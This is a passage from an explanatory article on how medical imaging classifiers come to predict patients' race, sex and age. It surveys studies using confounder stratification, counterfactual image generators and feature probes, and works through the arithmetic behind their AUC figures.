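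For a standard frontal chest X-ray, for example, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front (the posteroanterior view). If the patient is too ill to stand, technicians usually bring a portable machine and send the beam from front to back (anteroposterior), which makes the heart look larger.

Suppose that 60% of one racial group's X-rays are anteroposterior and 40% of another's are. The view is then associated with race, but the strength of the association limits how well the view alone can predict race. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two shares, and let $a$ be the AUC with which a network recognises the view. If the network's race score depends on nothing else, then

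$$\text{AUC}_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p_1 - p_2)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Even a network that classifies the view perfectly ($a = 1$) reaches only 0.60. Reaching 0.98 would require the shares to differ by 96 percentage points.

Stratification means testing the classifier within groups of images that share a value of the possible source, for example on anteroposterior X-rays alone. If the AUC for predicting race falls to 0.5, the classifier was relying only on the view. If the AUC stays high, the classifier can predict race from something other than the view, though it may still use the view when images differ in it.

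To balance the training data, researchers select images so that both racial groups have the same share of each view. A new network trained on these images gains nothing by using the view to predict race, so its AUC measures how well it can predict race from other cues. Researchers can also deliberately skew the data to test whether a network will use a candidate shortcut when it is strongly associated with race.

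An intervention changes the candidate source but keeps the patient the same, as in the contrast test for the invented pneumonia classifier. Software can't turn an anteroposterior X-ray into a posteroanterior one, so testing the view this way would require two X-rays of the same patient.

An acquisition setting can influence the score without being the whole cue. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the patches, an AUC of 0.98 means that the two groups' average scores are 2.9 standard deviations apart. If a difference in contrast accounts for 0.3 of that distance, equalising contrast reduces the distance to 2.6 and the AUC only to 0.97. A candidate that predicts race poorly alone can still contribute to the signal, since many weak cues can add up to a strong prediction.

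### Age, sex and illness in heart ultrasound

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart, with 433,469 from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. The table shows AUCs for sex and race, and the average error for age. Except in the last row, the networks used one standard view that shows all four heart chambers.

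| Trained on | Tested on | Sex | Age error (years) | White | Black | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.93 | 7.4 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Stanford | Cedars-Sinai | 0.85 | 9.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Cedars-Sinai | Cedars-Sinai | 0.84 | 9.7 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Cedars-Sinai, four views combined | Cedars-Sinai | 0.93 | 7.8 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction was weak and did not generalise well between hospitals. But the Stanford network, which was trained on many more patients with one video each, recognised race in Cedars-Sinai videos better than the single-view network trained at Cedars-Sinai did. The local network's low AUCs therefore underestimate how much information about race the Cedars-Sinai videos contain.

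The researchers then varied the confounders at Cedars-Sinai. Men made up 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients. When the training data had equal shares of men and women in each racial group, the AUC for White patients fell from 0.59 to 0.57. Next they skewed the data, so that at a skew of 80%, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of non-White patients were women. They did the same with age, split at 65. Across these experiments the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. As the skew neared 100%, the AUC for race approached the AUC for recognising sex (0.84) or age group (0.85). Skewing race had little effect on the prediction of sex or age.

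At 100% skew, "White" and "male" are the same label, so a network cannot learn to tell them apart from the data. The test videos must have had the same skew, because otherwise a network that recognised only sex would score about 0.5 for race. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.70 at 80% skew, and 0.515 with the hospital's actual difference of 4.4 percentage points between White and Black patients. Sex alone therefore explains little of the ordinary race prediction, which is consistent with the small drop after balancing. The skewed data show that a network will use a confounder when the association is strong enough, but the hospital's own data contain no association that strong.

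Illness is a better candidate for these videos. A simple model given only the patients' recorded illnesses distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the single-view network. Chronic kidney disease, for instance, was recorded for 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients. But similar AUCs don't show that the network used illness, because two equally accurate predictors can make mistakes on different patients. Stratifying by illness would be a better test. On chest X-rays, recorded diseases predicted race about as weakly as they did here, but the image networks did far better.

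Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, applied the idea to chest X-rays but skewed only the test data, which shows what an existing classifier uses. They trained a race classifier on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. At one extreme, every White patient in the test set was a man and every non-White patient a woman, and at the other the sexes were reversed. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 between the extremes. The same reversal with age groups, split at 40, lowered it from about 0.93 to 0.85.

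A network that recognised race only through sex would have gone from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Under the bell-curve assumption, this classifier separated racial groups about seven times as far as it separated men and women. Bachina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks may predict race mainly through confounders. Their results show that sex and age have some influence, but suggest that neither is the main cue. Another confounder could still be the main cue.

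Ultrasound may have given weak results because Duffy and colleagues removed everything outside the ultrasound beam, so the heart filled much of the picture. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that a classifier distinguished Black from White patients with very high accuracy using heart MRI scans, which also show the surrounding chest. Grad-CAM maps were strongest over fat beneath the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around it. Unlike the maps for chest X-rays, these maps marked features that researchers could name and test by removing them. The candidate sources still include both a patient trait (fat) and a product of the scan (artefacts).

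### Grey levels without the picture

The grey levels in an X-ray also depend on the machine and the body, because tube voltage, exposure and tissue thickness all affect how much radiation reaches the detector. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether grey levels alone predict race, using 298,827 frontal X-rays from three American academic centres and MIMIC-CXR. They counted the pixels at each of 255 grey levels and converted the counts to percentages. Shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change these percentages, so any cue they contain has no location that an attribution map could mark.

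The best model, a collection of decision trees, distinguished Black patients from everyone else with a reported AUC of 0.77, but that figure may be a misprint. In the results table, this model has an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 77.2%, while a neural network on the same data has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 68.4%. About a quarter of the images came from Black patients, so always answering "not Black" would be right about 75% of the time, more often than the tree model at its listed accuracy. If the tree model's accuracy and AUC are swapped in the table, the best AUC in the main comparison is 0.74, for Black against White patients at the University of Minnesota.

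Pooling the hospitals may also have inflated the results. By the paper's sample counts, about 54% of Black patients' images came from the three academic centres, compared with 28% of other patients' images. A model that recognised only whether an X-ray came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore get an AUC of about 0.63 for race. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes COVID-19 and pneumonia models that learned where the X-rays had been taken, so the worry is realistic. The decision trees' AUCs on single sources are safer evidence, and they ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, which is still better than chance.

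Body build could explain part of the signal, since thicker soft tissue changes the mix of grey levels. In each of four groups of Emory patients with similar body-mass index, all imaged on one model of machine, the trees distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for Emory as a whole. Body-mass index therefore seems to account for little of the signal, and the drop might be due to the smaller size of the groups. But Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the counts still encode aspects of body build.

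On average, Black patients' X-rays had fewer pixels at the bright levels typical of bone and some organs. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the bone-density explanation, in which denser bones make the image brighter. But it doesn't refute that explanation, because the software scaled each centre's images by their maximum grey value, and a pixel's brightness depends on everything in the beam's path.

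Burns and colleagues also trained networks on whole images from that one model of machine. The AUC for race was 0.99 and stayed there when they fixed the tube voltage, limited the exposure to a narrow range, or did both. Differences in these settings are therefore not necessary for recognising race.

Image acquisition and patient traits could still contribute to the signal. When a classifier's AUC is about 0.99, a value reported to two decimal places cannot show the loss of a moderately strong cue. An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 3.3 standard deviations between the two classes' mean scores. Removing an independent cue that would reach an AUC of 0.76 by itself lowers the classifier's AUC only to 0.987, which rounds to 0.99.

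The networks that used only grey levels should have been more sensitive to the settings, but their results were erratic. For distinguishing Black from White patients, the AUC was 0.65 without restrictions, 0.74 at a fixed voltage, 0.66 within the exposure range, and 0.62 with both restrictions. Burns and colleagues trained each network only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

In 2026, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* applied a standard contrast correction to X-rays before training disease models on them. The correction evens out the distribution of grey levels within small tiles of the image. A probe trained to predict race from each model's features had an AUC of 0.64 with or without the correction, and 0.62 in both cases on images from another hospital. If these models had encoded race mainly through overall contrast, the correction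 should have lowered the probe's AUC. But the researchers limited the correction's strength to avoid amplifying noise, so some of the original contrast differences probably remained.

### The view and other machine settings

Lotter examined acquisition directly in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). The preprocessing study cites this paper as finding that technical settings, including the view, contribute substantially to race recognition. The formula implies that the view alone cannot fully explain race recognition unless the racial groups have almost entirely different views. Otherwise, other settings or features of the body must also contribute.

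Lotter also reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. He did this by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients in anteroposterior X-rays and 30% in posteroanterior ones, whatever their race. If 60% of one group's sick patients have anteroposterior X-rays, the model misses

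$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 18\%$$

of that group. If the share in another group is 30%, it misses 24%. Lowering the threshold for posteroanterior X-rays until the model misses 10% there too brings both groups to 10%. The correction uses no information about race. It does cause more false alarms among healthy patients with that view, and it doesn't identify the cue that a race classifier uses.

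Lotfinia and colleagues found a gap that changing the threshold can address. They tested 117 disease models for chest X-rays, built on nine existing networks, separately in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Testing them separately mattered because most of the Black test patients (1,567 of 2,082) came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients (1,082 of 1,407) came from CheXpert, so pooling the data could have made a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races.

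No model had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But with one threshold for everyone, false-alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but their scores were higher in some groups than in others.

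A difference in views or in how ill the patients were could shift scores in this way. The pattern also appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues used a network with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output. A gap at the threshold can therefore arise in a network that has not learned to represent race.

Other follow-ups support acquisition as the cause less strongly. The preprocessing study followed Lotter in excluding side views, and its probe's AUC of 0.64 is well below the 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues reported for Black patients. Excluding side views may have contributed to the lower AUC, but the researchers also kept only one image per patient, included Hispanic patients and balanced diseases between racial groups in the test set. They also cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which removes much of the variation in how technicians frame the chest. Cropping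 left the probe's AUC unchanged at the training hospital (0.64) and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 at the other hospital, so framing can explain only a small part of what these models encoded.

*RadDiff* also attributes race recognition to acquisition, but the system's descriptions of X-ray sets are often wrong. On a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets whose differences radiologists had confirmed, its top-ranked descriptions scored 47% overall and 23% on the hardest pairs. The system ranks its descriptions with CheXzero, a diagnostic model that Yang and colleagues found to have racial bias. When RadDiff reports that one group's X-rays look normal more often, the difference may come partly from CheXzero.

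### Why race models still work at other hospitals

The chest X-ray race classifiers of Gichoya and colleagues still had AUCs of at least 0.91 on other datasets. This suggests that they did not rely only on the settings of one hospital. But the AUC scale makes the loss in performance look small. A fall from 0.98 to 0.91 reduces the separation between the groups from 2.9 to 1.9 standard deviations. For single slices of chest CT scans, Banerjee and colleagues report a fall from 0.92 to 0.80, or from 2.0 to 1.2 standard deviations. In both cases, at least a third of the separation was lost on the other datasets. Local settings may explain some of this loss, but the hospitals' patients also differed.

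The part that does carry over could come from patients' bodies or from practices that hospitals share. If patients of one race tend to arrive sicker at two hospitals, both will X-ray them in bed with a portable machine more often, and a model that uses that view to predict race will work at both, much as the positioning shortcut in the COVID-19 models carried over to Spain. Good results at a new hospital therefore rule out a cue that exists only at the training hospital, but not one that comes from shared practices.

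Burns and colleagues suggest a prospective study in which researchers give every patient the same scan on one machine, with one configuration and protocol, and control for body-mass index and disease. If a network trained on these scans still predicted race with an AUC near 0.98, it would almost certainly be using something about the body. If it did much worse than a network trained on the same number of routine X-rays from comparable patients, differences in acquisition would be the most likely explanation.

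## Generated images that show what would change a prediction

Researchers could test tube voltage, view and body-mass index because somebody had thought of them. When nobody can name a possible shortcut, generated images may suggest one. A counterfactual image is an image altered so that the classifier gives a different output. If a classifier predicts "male" for one picture of skin and "female" for an almost identical one, whatever differs between the two pictures may be the cue. An attribution map shows only where to look, but a pair of pictures can also show that the skin there became redder or hairier.

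### Moving an image across the threshold

When a search for what would change a prediction can alter any pixel, it often ends with faint noise that reverses the prediction but shows no recognizable feature. Researchers avoid this by searching only among images that a generator can produce. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. After training on thousands of real images, it produces a plausible image for most codes, and a small change to the code might add hair or darken the skin.

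The search starts either from a random code or from a real patient's image. In the second case another network, the encoder, finds a code from which the generator can rebuild the image. Let $C(G(z))$ be the classifier's predicted probability that the generated image comes from a woman. The gradient with respect to the code gives the direction that raises this probability fastest, so the program repeats the step

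$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z C(G(z)),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, until the probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. Subtracting the gradient until the probability falls below 0.05 gives the male image. The generator then decodes both codes, and a person compares the pictures.

Suppose the code has only two numbers, $h$ for hair and $r$ for redness, and the log odds of "male" are $2h + 0.5r$. If we start at $h = r = 0$, every step changes $h$ four times as much as $r$, and the probability of "male" reaches 0.95 at $h = 1.39$ and $r = 0.35$. A viewer would see a lot more hair and could easily miss that the skin was slightly redder.

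A method called StylEx changes one of the generator's numbers at a time. Here it would produce one series of pictures in which only hair changes and another in which only redness changes, and it would rank hair first. Real generators have thousands of these numbers, and a single number may still control several visible properties.

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They can redraw one masked region of a scan and leave the rest untouched, or redraw a whole X-ray with one attribute changed. In both cases, researchers choose the edit and then check whether it changes the classifier's output. This lets them test a hypothesis they already have, whereas they would use gradient search or StylEx to find one.

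### Sex in magnified images of skin

One study looked for cues that could explain how networks predict a patient's sex from dermoscopic images, then measured how much of the accuracy such cues accounted for. Dermoscopic images are magnified views of skin lesions and usually show no face, hand or other landmark. The images came from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The researchers trained five networks, which differed only in their random seed, on 45,924 images and tested them on 23,461 from other collection sites, so that a quirk of one clinic would be less likely to help. The networks reached an average AUC of 0.782.

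A separate experiment showed how this ability could harm a diagnosis. The researchers trained networks to distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it, and chose images so that the association between melanoma and sex reversed between training and testing. When women's odds of melanoma were half those of men in training and twice those of men in testing, the AUC at outside sites was 6% lower than with no association. In the most extreme settings, it fell below 0.5. Performance stayed high throughout on held-out images that had the same association as the training images.

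Among the archive's own sources, the odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185, so the association reverses between real clinics. But the largest difference is a factor of 2.5, compared with 4 in the experiment where performance fell by 6%.

To find out how the sex classifier worked, the researchers first checked the recorded data. Diagnosis and type of dermoscope were only weakly associated with sex, and some of these associations reversed at the test sites. The association with age was more consistent, since older patients were more often men in both sets.

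Next they sorted the images into 20 clusters by appearance, using features from a network trained on everyday photographs. They compared 100 images from the cluster with the highest ratio of predicted men to predicted women against 100 from the cluster with the lowest. Hair was far more common in the first set. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images also identified this difference when asked how the clusters differed.

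A cue as obvious as hair can hide others, so the researchers selected training images in which hair was equally common in both sexes, trained a new classifier and repeated the comparison. This time the cluster with the most predicted men had more of the stickers that clinicians use to point out a lesion.

To make the counterfactual images, the researchers trained a generator on ISIC images and ran the gradient search from random codes, with a limit of ten steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05. They discarded the roughly 60% of starting codes that failed, so the pairs come from images whose prediction was relatively easy to change. If the classifier used other cues in the discarded images, this search could have missed them.

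The researchers looked through 1,000 successful pairs and kept each difference that appeared in several pairs and always in the same direction. A board-certified dermatologist confirmed the list. Together with the earlier steps, this gave seven candidates: age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel.

### How much of the accuracy seven cues explain

A difference between generated pictures does not show how much the cue matters in real ones. The researchers measured this with a technique they call removal via balancing. It leaves the images and the classifier alone and gives each test image a weight, chosen so that the cue is no longer associated with sex. For an image with sex $y_i$ and cues $a_i$, the weight is

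$$w_i = \frac{1}{\hat{P}(y_i \mid a_i)},$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probability of that sex given the cues, estimated by logistic regression.

Suppose that hair appears in 60 of 100 men's images and 30 of 100 women's. Two thirds of the images with hair come from men, so each man's image with hair gets a weight of 1.5 and each woman's gets 3. Each group then counts as 90 images. Among the images without hair, the 40 from men get a weight of 2.75 and the 70 from women get 1.57, so each group counts as 110. Hair now appears in 45% of the weighted images of each sex. The AUC of a classifier that predicted sex from hair alone would fall from 0.65 to 0.5.

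The share of performance explained is the drop in AUC divided by the largest possible drop:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

Applying this to all the test images required labels for every cue, so the researchers labelled 1,000 images by hand and trained a separate network for each visible cue to label the rest. The networks had an AUC of about 0.95.

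All seven cues together explained about 44% of the above-chance performance, and hair alone explained about 37%. Balancing all seven cues therefore lowers the AUC from 0.782 to about 0.66, while balancing hair alone lowers it to about 0.68. If men's and women's scores are normally distributed, balancing all seven cues reduces the distance between their averages from 1.10 to 0.58 standard deviations. By either measure, roughly half of the signal remains unexplained.

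The largest known part of this unexpected ability therefore comes from hair, which anyone can see, although it took a systematic search to connect it with the classifier's predictions.

Age, redness and rulers each explained a smaller share, and pigmentation, stickers and gel explained almost nothing. The result for stickers is uninformative because only two test images contained one. The classifier may well have learned to use stickers and could still make mistakes at a clinic that uses them.

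Balancing cannot separate cues that occur together. For example, hair depends on which part of the body the image shows. If men's lesions were more often on the chest and women's on the lower leg, the classifier might use the skin texture at those sites, and balancing hair would remove part of that difference too. The 37% would then be too high an estimate of hair's role. It could also be too low, because the labels record only whether hair is present. If men's hair was also thicker or denser, balancing would not remove that difference.

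The researchers say that the technique does not establish causes. A direct test would be to erase the hair from the same images with editing software and run the classifier again, with equally large edits to hairless skin as a control.

### One visual change at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks, including race in chest X-rays and sex in photographs of the retina. Their generator starts from a real image $x$ and produces a reconstruction $G(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder. Training rewards realistic images and penalises both visible differences between $x$ and its reconstruction and differences between the outputs of the classifier under study for the two images. Without the second penalty, the generator could drop a subtle cue that contributes little to how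 the image looks.

The generator has 5,952 adjustable numbers. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and recorded how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They usually kept a number if this happened in about 10% of images from both classes or 20% from one, and its effect had a consistent direction. They adjusted the cut-off for each classifier so that roughly ten numbers remained.

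An edit of four standard deviations is very large, since only about one patient in 30,000 lies that far above the average under a bell curve. The procedure shows that the classifier can respond to a property, but its response to ordinary differences between patients may be much smaller.

A panel then interpreted the changes. For chest X-rays, it consisted of a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, an expert in human–computer interaction, and three researchers with backgrounds in epidemiology, health services and medical imaging. They watched animations in which one property changed along with the prediction. Some results served as positive controls, such as the cataract classifier's response to the spokes that a common type of cataract forms in the lens.

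The method also exposed a plausible shortcut. In photographs of the outer eye, thicker and darker eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.

The race classifier distinguished Black patients from everyone else in MIMIC-CXR with an AUC of 0.961. StylEx found nine candidate properties, and the panel examined three of them.

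| Change in the X-ray | Predicted probability of Black race | Panel's interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bones stand out more | Rises | Possibly denser bone, of unknown cause |
| Upper lungs look larger | Falls | Probably a confounder, such as chronic lung disease or unequal diagnosis of it |
| Collarbones sit higher relative to the top of the lungs | Falls | Probably a confounder, such as the view |

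The panel did not conclude that the difference in bones was biological, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured conditions can also affect bone density. Gichoya and colleagues' networks did not need differences among the brightest pixels, but a classifier may still respond to bone contrast when it is present.

The direction of the collarbone effect surprised the panel. Collarbones usually appear higher in anteroposterior X-rays, the view typical of portable machines. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the predicted probability of Black race. In the dataset, however, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were anteroposterior, compared with 75.9% of White patients', which could explain the direction of the effect. The view could explain very little of the classifier's accuracy, because by the formula for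 a classifier that uses only the view, a difference of seven percentage points gives an AUC of just 0.535.

The classifier that predicted sex from retinal photographs had an AUC of 0.939. StylEx found six properties, and the panel discussed one of them. More visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability of male sex, whereas earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel proposed that men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or in pigmentation at the back of the eye, and recommended further study.

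Unlike the dermoscopy study, this one did not calculate how much of the accuracy each property explains. Researchers could measure bone contrast in every X-ray and apply removal via balancing. Until someone does, the three race findings are hypotheses about what affects the classifier, and together they may account for only a small part of its performance.

### Whether an edit changes anything else

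A counterfactual image is useful evidence only if the edit changes nothing but the intended feature. Generators learn which features tend to occur together. For instance, if long hair and large breasts were both more common in images of women, a generator could change both even when the classifier used only one.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure such side effects. Its generator, RadCF, uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion, to convert an X-ray into a noise code, given the recorded sex, age, view and pleural effusion. The researcher changes one of these attributes, and RadCF converts the same code back into an X-ray. The code is supposed to preserve everything specific to the patient.

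No X-ray exists of the same person as the other sex, so the generated image can't be compared directly with a real one. Xing and colleagues instead test whether the generator returns the original image when no attribute is changed, and when an attribute is changed and then changed back. They also use separate classifiers to check whether the intended attribute changed and the others did not. The results below are for changing sex in a public collection of chest X-rays.

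| Generator | Recognised as the new sex | View preserved | Effusion status preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | 98.1% | 89.5% | 66.5% |
| Diffusion | 74.3% | 98.6% | 85.4% |
| Flow matching on pixels | 81.8% | 99.8% | 88.7% |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 99.7% | 80.7% |

The generator that changed the patient's sex most reliably also disturbed the signs of disease most often. Some of the apparent changes must be errors by the classifiers checking the images. Even so, if a diagnosis changed after one of these edits, an auditor could not assume that the model relied on sex, because the edit might also have added or removed signs of fluid around the lung.

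The same problem affects a test in which Xing and colleagues planted a shortcut. They trained effusion classifiers at ten strengths of association between view and effusion, and used RadCF to change the view. The effusion prediction changed in 11% of images for the classifier trained without the association, and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest association. The classifiers' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not clearly reveal the shortcut.

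The steep rise is good evidence that the edits can detect reliance on the view. The 11% is harder to interpret, because RadCF preserved effusion status in only 72.6% of images when it changed the view. If an auditor had only one model and its prediction changed in 20% of cases, they would need a comparison model to know whether that rate was too high.

Editing a small region limits the side effects. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, used a diffusion model to replace parts of CT scans with healthy tissue. Sybil is a network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one scan. The researchers removed the lung nodules in every combination and found that a simple formula described Sybil's log odds well:

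$$f \approx \mu + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij} n_i n_j.$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if it has been replaced, $\phi_i$ is its effect, $\phi_{ij}$ is an adjustment for the pair of nodules $i$ and $j$, and $\mu$ is the output for the same scan without nodules. If $\mu = -3$, $\phi_1 = 2$, $\phi_2 = 0.5$ and $\phi_{12} = -0.5$, the log odds with both nodules are $-1$. Removing both lowers the predicted risk from 27% to 5%, so the nodules account for 82% of the predicted risk.

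Sobieski and colleagues also replaced regions that Sybil's attention mechanism weighted heavily. In one patient with a benign nodule, half of the predicted risk came from two electrodes attached to the skin for a heart recording. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown. Replacing random regions of the lung had almost no effect, so Sybil was probably not just responding to the editing. These individual scans do not show how often such objects affect Sybil's predictions.

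The researchers also inserted 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, where they are more likely to be malignant. Its response to malignant nodules weakened near the outer edge of the lung, although the most common type of lung cancer often starts there.

To check that the edits looked real, two radiologists tried to tell whether 40 small blocks of tissue, half of them generated, were real. They were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But even if each radiologist judged all 40 blocks, the result would also be compatible with a true accuracy of about two thirds. More importantly, if radiologists cannot see the feature that reveals race, they cannot tell whether the generated tissue contains it.

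Sybil's attention also directed the search to localized objects, so a cue spread through the whole scan would remain in $\mu$ after every nodule was removed. Sobieski and colleagues found that $\mu$ tended to rise with the patient's age, and suggest that Sybil infers age from features such as bone density. The association was weak in one dataset (p = 0.05) and does not show which feature is responsible. Older patients may also have more lung damage, which would be a legitimate reason to predict a higher risk.

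### Cues that the pair of pictures leaves out

Generated images cannot reveal features that the generator fails to reproduce. RadCF works with a compressed version of the X-ray, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that detail lost in compression cannot be recovered. This could be a serious limitation for race, which networks can recognise from fine detail alone. To check for this loss, researchers could first run the race classifier on unedited reconstructions. If its AUC fell from 0.98 on the original X-rays to 0.80 on the reconstructions, the generator would have lost much of the signal they hoped to explain.

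StylEx trains its generator to preserve the classifier's output, which makes the generator less likely to lose the original cue. However, the generator could still replace that cue with something else that the classifier responds to in the same way.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using an image generator to explain a classifier explains one black box with another. Their method, which needs no generator, starts from an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased. It identifies a minimal set of pixels in the second image that is enough for the diseased classification. It then moves the values in a patch of the first image towards those of the identified pixels, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the prediction changes.

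Every edit can be traced to pixels that already affected the classifier. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on brain MRI and skin lesions, and report that its images stay closer to the originals than those from generative methods. They do not require the edited image to look like real disease, since an audit should also expose a classifier that responds to a meaningless patch. But the classifier may never encounter such a patch in practice, and editing only a patch is poorly suited to a cue that covers the whole image.

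Even if the generator is perfect, a viewer still has to be able to describe the change. In some of Lang and colleagues' cases, the experts could see something moving in the animation but could not say what it meant. One expert in each field also chose which properties the panel would discuss, partly by how clear the change was and whether it looked physiologically plausible. This saved time but favoured cues that people can already recognise. Six of the nine race properties and five of the six sex properties did not get a detailed review, and an unfamiliar cue could be among them.

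People can also misname a visible change. In the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays, darker images raised the predicted probability of abnormality. The paper's results section calls this overexposure, which is the correct term for a dark X-ray, but its abstract calls it underexposure.

Researchers can use a property even if they can't name it. If changing one of the generator's numbers reliably changes a race classifier's output, they can change the same number in other patients' X-rays and give the edited images to a diagnostic model. A change in the diagnosis would suggest that both models respond to the same property, provided the edit did not alter signs of the disease.

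## Testing whether a diagnostic model uses the attribute it encodes

A researcher who doesn't know which image cue a model uses still has each patient's recorded race, sex and age. With those labels, she can test whether a diagnosis depends on one of these attributes, whatever part of the image reveals it. A probe is the easiest place to start, but it only shows that the model encodes the attribute, which doesn't establish that the model uses it to make the diagnosis.

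### What a probe measures

A typical disease model computes its score from internal features $h$ as $w^\top h + b$. A probe keeps $h$ but replaces $w$ with new weights, so its AUC does not depend on the weights that determine the diagnosis.

In the invented pneumonia classifier, whitening and contrast had separate features. Two tasks can also use the same features without influencing each other. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, that the disease score is $h_1 + h_2$, and that a patient belongs to one group if $h_1 - h_2$ is positive and to the other if it is negative. Then

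$$\text{Cov}(h_1 + h_2,\; h_1 - h_2) = \text{Var}(h_1) - \text{Var}(h_2) = 0,$$

and for bell curves of this kind, zero covariance means independence. A probe would identify every patient's group, but the disease scores would have the same distribution in both groups.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compares the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The sensitivity is perfect because a probe could copy $w$. A well-trained probe should therefore predict race at least as well as the disease score does, and if it cannot predict race, the score cannot separate the groups either.

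To examine specificity, they trained race probes on four networks using chest X-rays from CheXpert. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the others.

| Source of the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
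| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never been trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to use race to diagnose disease, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease model's did. Probes for sex had AUCs above 0.90 on the ImageNet network and on both disease models, one of which was trained only on men. However, the disease model's last layer could still use features that predict race, even if training on disease did nothing to create them.

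### Glocker and colleagues' other checks for race

Glocker and colleagues then compared error rates between groups on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients without the label got a false positive. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with disease whom the model classifies as healthy.

Groups can have different error rates because their patients differ in age or illness, so the researchers also built resampled test sets. They drew patients with replacement until the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

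| Dataset and measure | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert, false "no finding" | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, false "no finding" | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, effusions detected | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusions detected | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding" and almost none of it for pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the "no finding" gap came mainly from differences between the patients in each group, not from bias in the model. Even if they are right, the actual Black patients in MIMIC-CXR still had the higher rate of missed disease. Resampling can also hide a shortcut. Black patients in both datasets were younger on average, so if a model used youth as a sign of health, matching the groups by age would remove the racial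 gap but leave the shortcut in place.

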